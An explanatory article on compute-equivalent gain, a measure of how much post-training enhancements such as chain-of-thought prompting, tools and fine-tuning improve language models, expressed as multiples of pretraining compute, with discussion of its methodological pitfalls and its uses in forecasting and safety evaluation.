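# Compute-equivalent gain: measuring post-training enhancements in units of pretraining compute

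## What compute-equivalent gain measures and where the idea came from

Compute-equivalent gain (CEG) measures how much a technique improves an AI model after its main training is over. It is expressed as a multiple of the computation used in that training. A gain of 5 on a test means that the developer would have needed five times as much computation in the main training run to reach the same score without the technique. Davidson, Denain and colleagues introduced the measure under this name in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), and forecasters and AI governance researchers have used it since.

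### Training, compute and what comes afterwards

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a large language model. In this stage, the model learns to predict text across a very broad body of data. The usual measure of its size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations the hardware performs, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training an ordinary language model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and a token is a word or a piece of one. Davidson and colleagues use this rule to estimate that OPT-66B, which has 66 billion parameters and was trained on 280 billion tokens, took about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

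Performance improves fairly regularly with compute. When researchers train models of one design at several sizes, the error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, as compute grows. Scores on particular tests mostly rise too, but less smoothly. The trend is most regular within a model family, a set of models of different sizes with the same architecture, data and training recipe. It also depends on how the developer divides compute between a bigger model and more data. The division that gives the best performance for a given amount of compute is called compute-optimal, or often Chinchilla-optimal, after the model that made it known.

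Many developers deliberately depart from that division because smaller models are cheaper to run. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) considers a developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens for users over its lifetime. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data to reach the same quality saves 17% of the total compute for training and inference. This makes training compute a less reliable guide to capability, because the smaller model used more training FLOP than its performance required.

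After pretraining, developers and users can still improve the model a good deal. A post-training enhancement is any technique that does so, and Davidson and colleagues sort them into five kinds:

- Tool enhancements teach the model to use something outside itself, such as a calculator, a search engine or a web browser. This often takes some fine-tuning, a short further round of training on chosen examples.
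- Prompting enhancements change the text that goes into the model. The user may put a few solved problems in front of the question, or ask the model to reason step by step.
- Scaffolding enhancements are programs around the model that give it memory, split a task among several copies of it, or let it act and then look at the result. Most AI agents are of this kind.
- Solution-choice enhancements generate many answers and submit one, by majority vote or with the help of a second model that scores the candidates.
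- Data enhancements supply better material for fine-tuning, for instance scientific papers with their formulas intact, or worked explanations from a larger model.

These kinds of enhancement overlap. A scaffold often generates several candidate solutions too, and tools help little if the model hasn't been trained to use them.

### The definition

Suppose one technique adds ten percentage points on a test of competition mathematics and another adds ten points on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Which is the bigger improvement? The scores cannot settle it. Ten points may be a large step on one test and a small one on the other, and some benchmarks do not use percentages at all: language-modelling tests report perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, where lower is better. Davidson and colleagues wanted a common currency, and chose training compute because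 it tracks general capability so well. Their calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the performance p of a model with training compute C and without the enhancement. The training should be compute-optimal, so that C is the least compute that could have produced p.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model with the same compute C and with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C' that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*, again with compute-optimal training.
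4. Divide: the compute-equivalent gain is C'/C.

Models without the enhancement are "plain models" in what follows, and the curve of their performance against training compute is the baseline curve. If P(C) is the baseline curve and P*(C) the performance of enhanced models, then C' is the solution of P(C') = P*(C), and

CEG = C'/C = P⁻¹(P*(C)) / C.

In a hypothetical example, a plain model with 10^23 FLOP of pretraining answers 40% of the questions on a test, and the same model with an enhancement answers 55%. Plain models of that family reach 55% only at 5 × 10^23 FLOP, so the CEG is 5. On a graph of score against compute, the 15-point improvement is the vertical distance between the plain and enhanced curves at 10^23 FLOP, and the CEG is the horizontal distance between them at a score of 55%. The compute axis is normally logarithmic, so a factor of 5 appears as a distance of about 0.7 orders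 of magnitude (an order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten).

The definition assumes that the extra compute goes into more pretraining on the same broad data, with none used to practise for the test. The gain is specific to a model family, because each family has its own baseline curve. A gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make an enhancement as useful as five times more pretraining, because more pretraining tends to help with nearly all tasks, while an enhancement such as a calculator helps with arithmetic. The ratio also excludes the resources needed to create and run the enhancement. Davidson and colleagues separately report the one-time compute for fine-tuning and the increase in inference compute, which is the computation used each time the model answers a request. They do not count human labour.

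One can also measure the gain by how much less compute an enhanced model needs to match a given plain one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) takes this approach in extending the framework from post-training techniques to pretraining algorithms. It defines the gain as a function f(C), such that the better algorithm with compute C/f(C) matches the older one with compute C. The two measures differ unless the curves are parallel on a logarithmic axis, so anyone who quotes a CEG should state which measure it is and at what scale it holds.

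### Earlier measures of the same form

For a few years before 2023, researchers had been expressing improvements as equivalent amounts of compute or data. Two papers from 2021 used data.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, asked what pretraining on ordinary text is worth to a model that must then learn to write Python code. They trained models on Python from scratch, trained others on text first and then fine-tuned them on Python, and compared the two at equal model size. The "effective data transferred" is the additional Python that a from-scratch model would have needed to reach the same error. For a model of 40 million parameters with 300,000 characters of Python to learn from, the pretraining was worth roughly 1,000 times that amount. In the range where data is scarce, the quantity followed a simple law,

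D_T = k · (D_F)^α · N^β,

where D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F the fine-tuning data, N the number of parameters, and k, α and β are constants. For the passage from text to Python, α came out at 0.18 and β at 0.38. It follows that the multiplier D_T/D_F shrinks as data becomes more plentiful: with ten times as much Python, pretraining multiplies it by a factor between six and seven times smaller. For small models with abundant Python the benefit even turned negative, and they ended up worse than models that had never seen the text. A multiplier of this kind belongs to the conditions of its measurement, and the same holds for CEG.

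A month later, Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, applied the idea to a technique that would now count as a post-training enhancement. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large in two ways, either with a generic classifier on top of the model or with a prompt that turned each task into filling in a blank. They did this with training sets ranging from ten examples to the full data, 1,892 runs in all, and plotted accuracy against the number of examples. They measured the prompt's worth in examples as the horizontal distance between the two curves, averaged over the range of accuracies both reached. The prompt was worth about 3,500 examples on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and about 750 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, it was worth minus 424.

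Le Scao and Rush also ran a control in which they replaced the meaningful answer words in the prompt ("yes", "no", "maybe") with random first names. On MNLI, nearly all of the prompt's advantage remained. Expressing a benefit as an equivalent number of examples measures its size without identifying its cause.

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) used compute as the unit for measuring performance in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The problem it addressed was much like that of the two ten-point improvements. In its example, the shooting game StarPilot, the player earns one point for each enemy destroyed and ten for reaching the end of the level. Averaging 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, and averaging 15 or 20 takes not much more. Five points therefore represent different amounts of ability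 at different places on the scale, and the learning curves are uneven.

Their remedy was to make compute itself the score. The intrinsic performance of any player is the least compute with which a model of any size in a given family could be trained to the same average return. Plotted this way, the best models at each budget lie on a straight line by construction. What is not true by construction is that the rest of the data falls into order as well. Hilton and colleagues found that intrinsic performance I obeys, approximately,

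I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E),

where N is the number of parameters, E the number of interactions with the game, and the other letters are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the one in the law for transfer). Either a small model or too little experience can hold performance down, and the two shortfalls add up. The law held, after an early transient, in three such games, in a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2 and in a toy task with handwritten digits. Switching a game between its easy and its hard mode had no obvious particular effect on the exponents, and Hilton and colleagues suggest a reason: people call a game easy when a near-perfect score comes cheaply, but the way points map on to compute seems to make no difference to the learning algorithm. That is a fair argument for distrusting points. The method has its own weakness, though. To save expense they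 read several compute budgets off snapshots of a single training run, where properly each budget needs a run with its own settings, and they call their exponents uncertain for that reason.

CEG is the ratio of two intrinsic performances, C' for the enhanced model and C for the plain model, both measured against the plain family. Davidson and colleagues note this connection between CEG and intrinsic performance. Another way to handle an uneven score, besides converting it into compute, is to use a rating system. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) used a variant of Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, in the games StarPilot and Craftax. With it they predicted the performance of training runs up to a hundred times larger than the ones they had fitted.

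In July 2023, Villalobos and David Atkinson published *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos, 2023), a report for the research group Epoch AI. It examined techniques that let a developer use more compute to run a model and less to train it, or the reverse, and so expressed the value of inference compute in units of training compute. Villalobos later wrote the December paper with three co-authors, widening the scope to enhancements that mostly leave inference compute unchanged.

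### What the 2023 survey found

Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains from published papers on fourteen enhancements and ran no experiments of their own. In most cases they looked for a small enhanced model that had outscored a larger plain one, then took the ratio of the two models' training compute. Most of the enhancements produced gains of more than 5x, and some more than 20x. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the pretraining compute and sometimes less than 0.01%. Inference often took no more compute than before, but in some cases it took a hundred times more. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a summary of the paper for general readers, gives the usual range as 5x to 30x "for relevant benchmarks".

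The word "relevant" matters there, since a technique that gained 20x on one benchmark could gain nothing on another. Davidson and colleagues are not highly confident in any single estimate but find the estimates informative in aggregate. This is reasonable for random error, which tends to average out over many cases, but less convincing for a bias that all the cases share. They point out that people who invent a technique choose the tests on which to show it. Inventors are also more likely to publish a comparison with a bigger model when it makes the technique look good, so "more than 5x" is best read as a statement about published successes.

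The survey's findings also reflect their time, since it covers techniques from 2020 to 2023 on models such as GPT-3 and PaLM. The first reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before they answer, arrived in late 2024.

### What people want the number for

CEG suited forecasters because many of them already worked in units of training compute. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive estimated how much compute it would take to train a system like the human brain, and converted better algorithms into an equivalent increase in compute. The result is "effective compute", which is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from algorithms. A CEG has the right unit to be another factor in that product. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth of effective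 compute from pretraining at more than 10x a year and adds a further 3x a year for post-training enhancements, based on an informal estimate by Anthropic. If the two factors can simply be multiplied, the total is 30x a year.

Safety evaluation is a second use. A developer might test a new model for dangerous capabilities, find it below the level of concern and release it, only for somebody to build a better scaffold a year later. Davidson and colleagues conclude that such tests give a lower bound on what the model can do. They say evaluators should apply the best enhancements available, and developers should keep a safety buffer by triggering protective measures below the dangerous level. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten, and the threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks.

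A reliable rate of gain would show how large the buffer should be, but developers have mostly managed without one. In a later version of its policy, Anthropic committed to assessing whether a model would stay below the thresholds "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the 2024 revision of this responsible scaling policy (RSP), quotes the timetable. It required a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or after six months of accumulated enhancements, up from three months previously. The fourfold trigger left out post-training, so Anthropic relied on the time interval to cover enhancements. Anthropic has since restructured the policy around a safety roadmap and risk reports, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. The gap extends beyond one company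 and one year. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 25% for its account of how post-training enhancements enter its assessments, and asked for the size of the uncertainty or of the buffer.

Some laws and proposals use training compute to decide which models need oversight. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) describes an international agreement, proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval above 10^22. These thresholds work to the extent that training compute predicts capability. An enhancement with a CEG of 10 lets a model trained with just under 10^24 FLOP perform, on the tests used to measure the gain, like an unenhanced model trained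 with nearly 10^25. For related reasons, Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, expects the shift of spending from pretraining to inference to affect AI governance, possibly profoundly.

Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. Fine-tuning at 0.01% of that would cost $5,000, which many people can afford, and a regulator who watches for large training runs would not notice the fine-tuning.

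### An attempt at a trend

All these uses require an estimate of how fast gains accumulate on a model after it has been released or stolen. In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate this rate in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, written for SaferAI, an organisation that works on risk assessment for advanced models. They combined the 2023 survey's estimates with some of their own and ordered them by date.

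Two adjustments followed, both by judgement. First they scaled each gain down to what it might be on an "average task". They grouped the benchmarks into clusters such as coding, mathematics and question answering, and as a very rough rule let a technique that helped in only one of five clusters count for a fifth of its gain. Secondly they had to combine techniques, which surely overlap. Within each of the five kinds they guessed at the overlap case by case. Across the kinds they sorted the totals from the largest, C_0, to the smallest, C_4, and computed

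total CEG = C_0 · C_1^M · C_2^(M²) · C_3^(M³) · C_4^(M⁴), with M = 0.6.

The largest gain therefore counts in full, and each further gain counts for less. If three kinds of enhancement have gains of 100, 10 and 10 and the rest add nothing, the total is about 900, whereas multiplying the gains would give 10,000.

The fitted trend was one order of magnitude of CEG per year, but it depended heavily on the constant M. Setting M = 0.3 gave 0.6 orders of magnitude per year, or a fourfold gain, while M = 0.8 gave 1.6, or a fortyfold gain. Anthropic's informal 3x figure is just under 0.5 orders of magnitude, below the whole range. Lifland and colleagues rightly ask readers not to take the fitted trend too seriously. People used more compute on enhancements over the period, which raises the slope, but many improvements were missing from the data because nobody could quantify them, which lowers it.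 Lifland and colleagues expected the two errors to roughly cancel, but had little evidence that they do.

They also came to doubt CEG as a unit. They write that the "average task" is not well-defined, and that for any particular domain it is better to analyse benchmarks from that domain. A high CEG may only show that extra pretraining does little for the skill in question. Over long periods the comparison becomes unclear, because the imagined plain model could receive only a thousand times more hardware, or its developers could also adjust the training as they would in practice. They also saw a likely ceiling on what enhancements can do, since none will plausibly make GPT-2 program like GPT-4. They advised running experiments that hold the base model fixed and try enhancements in combination, using CEG only for small local changes, and otherwise tracking raw performance directly.

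## Choosing the benchmark, the model family and the baseline

Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting twice. This technique has a model write out its reasoning before it answers, either by showing it worked examples or by telling it to think step by step. With Google's PaLM models, they found a gain of about 9x on school mathematics problems and more than 67x on a word puzzle. With a set of Anthropic models, they found gains between 1.2x and 2x on seven datasets and 0.05x on another. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests, models and baseline performance.

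### What counts as plain

A plain model may still have enhancements other than the one under study. Its prompt may contain a few solved examples (few-shot) rather than only the question (zero-shot), and its developer may have fine-tuned it for the task or for following instructions in general. Which of these the baseline includes can matter more than the enhancement. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters outscored the 175-billion-parameter version when only the smaller model was given solved examples, so Davidson and colleagues put the gain from the examples alone at more than 26x. On two other tests the gain was about 2x.

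Chain-of-thought prompts usually contain solved examples, so comparing them with a zero-shot baseline would count any benefit from the examples as a benefit of the reasoning. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the source of the PaLM scores, avoided this by giving the baseline model examples with only the final answers. In preliminary experiments they also raised the number of those examples from 8 to 16, and the baseline still scored lower than chain-of-thought prompting.

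A weak baseline can also hide which part of a method produces the improvement. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment in which a small model learned from a larger model's solutions to programming puzzles. Fine-tuning on solutions that a Python interpreter had checked raised the small model's success rate from 7.5% to 38.2%, while fine-tuning on unchecked solutions raised it to 21.5%. Checking therefore added about 17 percentage points, but a comparison with only the original model would have attributed about 31 to it.

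Where a paper reports several plain baselines, Davidson and colleagues use the strongest, which lowers the estimate. That is the right rule for judging a single technique. A forecaster who wants the combined effect of all enhancements since pretraining needs the bare pretrained model as the baseline instead.

### Models with too little or too much data

The definition of CEG assumes compute-optimal training, and few real models meet it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted their error in predicting text as

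L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, E the error that would remain for a perfect model, and the other letters are fitted constants. Compute is about 6ND, so a developer with a bigger budget can enlarge the model, the data or both. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in roughly equal proportion. The usual rule of thumb, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats, is 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had 1.7.

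Developers of that period mostly enlarged the model and kept the data at around 300 billion tokens. In the formula, this shrinks A/N^α but leaves B/D^β fixed, so the error cannot fall below E + B/D^β however large the model gets. The extra compute therefore looks less effective than it would have if developers had used some of it to train on more data.

Two models trained with the same compute can score differently on a benchmark, so the estimated gain depends on which one is the baseline. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and saw 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. A small enhanced model that scored 64% and took a tenth of that compute to train would score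 above Gopher, which suggests a gain of more than 10x, but below Chinchilla, which suggests a gain of less than 10x.

The bias is easy to write down. Let w be the compute a developer spent on a model divided by the least compute that could have produced the same plain score, so that w is 1 for a compute-optimal model and larger for any other. Suppose a small enhanced model, with compute C_S, ties with a large plain one, with compute C_L. The naive gain is C_L/C_S. But a well-proportioned model could have reached the large model's score with C_L/w_L, and one as good as the small model before its enhancement would have cost C_S/w_S. Therefore

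corrected CEG = (C_L/C_S) · (w_S/w_L).

The naive ratio is too high if the large model is undertrained (too few tokens for its size, so w_L exceeds 1) and too low if the small model is overtrained (too many tokens for its size, so w_S exceeds 1). If w_L and w_S are equal, the errors cancel. These corrections assume that the enhancement helps a badly proportioned model as much as a well-proportioned one with the same plain score.

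### Chain-of-thought prompting on PaLM

Google trained PaLM at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, each on 780 billion tokens. Because the amount of data was the same, training compute is proportional to model size, so the 540-billion-parameter model used 8.7 times as much compute as the 62-billion-parameter one. The percentages below are from Wei and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Plain 62B | 62B with chain of thought | Plain 540B |
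|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 9.6 | 29.9 | 17.9 |
| MAWPS (easier mathematics) | 61.8 | 80.3 | 79.2 |
| Sports (is a sentence plausible?) | 72.1 | 93.6 | 80.5 |
| SVAMP (mathematics, varied wording) | 48.2 | 46.7 | 69.4 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step yes-or-no questions) | 58.4 | 63.4 | 68.6 |
| AQuA (algebra, multiple choice) | 25.6 | 22.4 | 25.2 |

The 9x figure comes from GSM8K, where the 62B model with chain of thought comfortably beats the plain 540B model. The figure of more than 67x comes from a puzzle in which the model must join the last letters of two words. The 8B model with chain of thought scored over 18% on this puzzle, while the plain 540B model, which is 67.5 times as large, scored 7.6%.

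The bias just described affects these ratios. The three PaLM models had about 98, 13 and 1.4 tokens per parameter, from smallest to largest. In the GSM8K comparison, the 62B model is near the recommended proportion and the 540B model is far below it, so 9x is too high. Davidson and colleagues say they also overestimate the gain in the letter puzzle, because the 540B model is undertrained. By the 20-token rule, though, the 8B model is overtrained, which offsets some of the error. The puzzle has a more serious problem, which is that plain PaLM's score rises only from 2.6% to 7.6% over a 67-fold increase in compute. When the baseline improves so little with compute, any enhancement can look very large.

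Wei and colleagues say that chain-of-thought prompting helps most when the task is hard and takes several steps of reasoning, the model is large, and the scaling curve is relatively flat. The benchmarks that show the technique at its best are therefore likely to be ones where extra pretraining improves scores only slightly, which inflates the compute-equivalent gain.

In their results, the gain also depends on which benchmarks one reports. They used five arithmetic and five commonsense benchmarks, and the prompted 62B model beat the plain 540B model on three of the ten: GSM8K, MAWPS and Sports. "About 9x" fairly describes the gain on those three. On SVAMP and AQuA, the prompting lowered the 62B model's score.

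### The same technique on Anthropic's models

Davidson and colleagues knew that PaLM was a poor family for the purpose and looked for another. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had tested Anthropic models of several sizes on eight multiple-choice datasets, with and without written reasoning. Their subject was whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reaches its answer, but the accuracies served for a second estimate. Davidson and colleagues drew a straight line through the plain scores at 52 and 175 billion parameters, against the logarithm of size, and read off the size at which a plain model would match the 52B model with chain of thought. That amounts to

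CEG = 10^(Δ/m),

where Δ is the number of points that the prompting adds at 52B and m the number of points that plain models gain from a tenfold increase in size. The slope sits in the exponent, so errors in it have large effects: halving m squares the gain.

The results were 1.2 on MMLU, 1.3 on LogiQA, 1.4 on TruthfulQA and the easy part of the science test ARC, 1.5 on ARC's harder part, 1.7 on OpenBookQA and 2 on HellaSwag, but only 0.05 on AQuA.

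Prompting improved accuracy on AQuA, but a value of 0.05 implies that it did great harm, because it means a plain model with a twentieth of the compute would have done as well as the prompted one. The value is misleading because the plain 175B model scored below the plain 52B model, which makes m negative. If, for illustration, the larger model was one point worse, the line falls by 1.9 points for each tenfold increase in size, so higher scores correspond to smaller models. If prompting adds 2.5 points at 52B, the formula then gives 10^(−1.3), or 0.05. If prompting added 5 points, the "gain" would drop to 0.002, and if it lowered the score by 2.5 points, the "gain" would be about 20. Because the result falls as prompting helps more, it can't be used to measure the benefit. In Lanham and colleagues' results for the 175B model, chain of thought raised accuracy on AQuA from 28% to 43%, the largest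 improvement on any of the eight datasets.

The HellaSwag figure is also suspect, because it does not carry over to the larger model. At 52B it is the highest usable figure, 2x, but at 175B HellaSwag was the only dataset on which the prompting lowered accuracy, from 71% to 66%.

Davidson and colleagues offer two reasons why these gains are so much lower than PaLM's. The tasks are less mathematical, and the models are probably less undertrained, since they date from well after the work on Chinchilla. Both reasons are plausible, but the comparison cannot separate their effects from each other or from those of other differences between the studies. Anthropic had already fine-tuned these models with human feedback to act as assistants, so the plain baseline was stronger. The prompt was only an instruction to think step by step, whereas Wei and colleagues wrote out examples. AQuA is the only dataset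 common to both studies, but it doesn't help explain the gap because plain PaLM also got slightly worse on it between 62B and 540B.

The second estimate has another weakness. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) describes the models as a single unnamed proprietary family, and Lanham and colleagues do not report how many tokens each was trained on. Davidson and colleagues assumed that every size saw the same number of tokens, as in earlier Anthropic work. But a family trained on a constant amount of data cannot be compute-optimal at every size, so this assumption conflicts with the hope that these models were. If the data had grown in proportion to the parameters, compute would grow as the square of model size, and the range of 1.2x to 2x would become roughly 1.4x to 4x. A gain in the low single digits still seems the best estimate for ordinary multiple-choice tests.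 For multi-step arithmetic, PaLM does show a large gain, but 9x is probably too high.

### Comparing different families

Sometimes no larger plain model of the same family exists, and the estimate has to compare models from different families. Davidson and colleagues did this for Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that can call a calculator and a search engine, and for Orca, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model that Microsoft fine-tuned on detailed explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests, and the survey's estimate of its gain is about 10x.

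The 10x figure rests on a guess about ChatGPT's training compute, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Orca took about 8 × 10^22 FLOP. Davidson and colleagues assumed that ChatGPT took between 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the figure for GPT-3, and 2 × 10^24, a tenth of their estimate for GPT-4. The ratio is then between 4 and 24, with a geometric midpoint of 10. The two models also differ in architecture and training data, so any advantage LLaMA has in these is wrongly credited to the explanations. OpenAI had also tuned ChatGPT to follow instructions, so it is not an unenhanced baseline, and this biases the estimate downwards. The result shows that a small model can catch up with a larger one by learning from it, but 10x could be wrong by a large factor in either direction as a measure of what the explanations contributed.

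### Models that have practised for the test

Even when their compute is known, two model families may differ in how closely their training data resemble the benchmark. Training on the test task means using knowledge of the test while preparing the model, for example by including question-and-answer material in pretraining. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, regard this as acceptable or at least unavoidable, and distinguish it from contamination, which is cheating by training on the test's own questions.

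Among 56 base models with known token counts, those from after November 2023 beat earlier ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K at equal pretraining compute. Fine-tuning every model on the same task material reduced the differences to half a point. This material was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Fine-tuning only the older models in this way recreated a gap of similar size.

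The advantage of newer models depended heavily on question format. They had no advantage on the standard forms of ARC and HellaSwag, where the evaluator checks which ending the model assigns the highest probability. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, with the options listed, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Memorised answers would have helped in both formats, so practice at multiple choice is the better explanation.

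This creates two problems for CEG. If the enhanced model comes from a newer family than the unenhanced one, up to 19 points of the measured gain on GSM8K may have nothing to do with the enhancement. And within one family, the measured gain from fine-tuning depends on how much practice the model already got in pretraining. Before the adjustment, Pythia models scored no better than chance on either test, while Qwen 1.5, which had instruction data in its pretraining, looked far better. Afterwards, Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 followed much the same trend. A fine-tuning technique would therefore seem to add a great deal to Pythia but rather little to Qwen 1.5.

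Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving all models the same task-specific fine-tuning before comparing them. This is good advice when the enhancement is a prompt, tool or scaffold. The fine-tuning uses very little compute compared with pretraining, and it brings the baseline closer to a log-linear trend in compute. On MMLU, the share of variation in accuracy explained by that trend rose from 63% to 95%. But if the enhancement is itself fine-tuning on task data, this adjustment would remove much of the effect being measured. It makes more sense to compare such an enhancement with fine-tuning on an equal amount of ordinary fine-tuning data.

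Newer evidence supports the case against using raw base models as baselines. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for some 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026. Base models with more compute often scored below base models with less. The upper range of scores after post-training, which they fitted at the 98th percentile, rose much more steadily with compute. Base models were already close to that upper range on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but well below it on hard mathematics and instruction following. Using a raw base model as the baseline will therefore make post-training look modest on tests like MMLU-Pro and powerful on the others. The upper range was fairly stable over time on four of six benchmarks, but it kept rising in mathematics, so a mathematics baseline built on older models soon becomes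 too easy to beat.

### Fixing the tests in advance

Inventors can pick a favourable metric as well as favourable datasets, and the metric can matter as much. The most extreme case in the 2023 survey is InstructGPT, OpenAI's version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human demonstrations and ratings. Its gain was more than 3,900x when measured by how often human raters preferred its answers, which is what the training optimised. The gain was more than 130x on three other language tests, and there was no gain on many others.

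Davidson and colleagues added some selection of their own. Where a benchmark allowed several pairings of a small enhanced model with a larger plain one, they kept the pairing with the highest gain unless they had a specific reason to reject it. This would be sound if each gain were an exact lower bound, since the highest lower bound is the most informative. But benchmark scores are noisy, so the highest of several estimated gains will tend to be too high.

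### A controlled design

The experiment that Davidson and colleagues asked for would remove most of these problems. Researchers would take the enhanced and plain models from one family, train them compute-optimally, and test them on benchmarks specified in advance. The experiment should also follow Davidson and colleagues' rule about the strongest plain baseline.

Few groups can afford to train such a family at large scale, and most developers now overtrain their smaller models on purpose. The correction formula suggests a cheaper substitute, which is a pair of models trained on about the same number of tokens per parameter. Only the ratio w_S/w_L matters, and under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, such models waste compute by about the same factor. Two equally overtrained models therefore make a better pair than one optimal model and one undertrained one. Reporting tokens per parameter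 for each model lets readers check how closely the two match.

Researchers should fix the benchmark, the question format and the metric in the plan. They should also write the plain prompt as carefully as the enhanced one, because wording alone can change scores a lot. On a coin-flip tracking task, Wei and colleagues got 99.6% with one person's worked examples and 71.4% with another's, compared with 50% for the plain prompt.

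Checks for copied test questions are now common. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports comparing all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for shared text and similar meaning. Such a check finds leaked or paraphrased questions, but it would not have found the multiple-choice practice behind the 7 points on MMLU. Equal fine-tuning is still the remedy for that.

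When testing tools and agents, researchers must also confirm that the model used the enhancement. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark task that had passed every check, yet the agent worked on it for 41 turns without calling the tool under test. It recommends recording, for each task, whether the enhanced system used the component and whether the plain system could access it another way. Dropping tasks where the tool went unused is reasonable if the rule for doing so was set before the results came in, but the gain then applies only to tasks on which the model uses the tool.

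## Bounding the gain by comparing a small enhanced model with a larger plain one

Once the benchmark, model family and baseline are fixed, two published scores can be enough to bound the gain. If a small model with an enhancement outscores a larger plain model, matching its score with a plain model would take more training compute than the larger model used. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore greater than the larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's. Davidson and colleagues give their rules for choosing such pairs in an appendix to their 2023 survey.

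### The procedure

Call the enhanced model E and the larger plain model L, and write C for training compute and P for the score. The rule is

if P(E) > P(L), then CEG > C(L)/C(E).

The bound relies on the baseline curve rising with compute. If a plain model with less compute than L could outscore L, the bound would not follow.

Davidson and colleagues require that the larger model, L, lacks the enhancement, that the smaller model, E, has it, and that L used more training compute. Where possible, E should also score higher than L, and the two should share an architecture and training method, apart from model size and the amount of data. If E scores below L, but the gap is small relative to how much scores vary across model sizes, they use the ratio of training compute as a rough point estimate. If no pair from one model family exists, they look for the most similar pair.

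They keep the highest ratio on each benchmark, but came across four reasons to reject a pair:

- The plain model is not the strongest plain baseline in the paper.
- The enhanced model has other enhancements besides the one under study. This excluded some pairs for InstructGPT and for WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that can use a web browser.
- The paper reports fine-tuning on datasets of several sizes. They use the largest, because they care most about the more capable models.
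- Several settings give the same ratio, as with the programming system AlphaCode, which generated between a thousand and a million candidate programs per problem. They pick one arbitrarily.

They also leave out tests graded by a language model, tests of fairness or safety, and tasks they consider unrepresentative of the actual gains. The last exclusion requires judgement, so two careful people could follow the same procedure and report different numbers.

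### Working out the compute

Training compute is usually estimated as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, explains the factor of six. Running a token through the model takes two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes another four. The estimate ignores attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, which typically accounts for less than 10% of the total. For the largest GPT-3 model, the estimate is 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion, or 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP.

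The ratio for a pair is therefore

C(L)/C(E) = (N_L/N_E) · (D_L/D_E).

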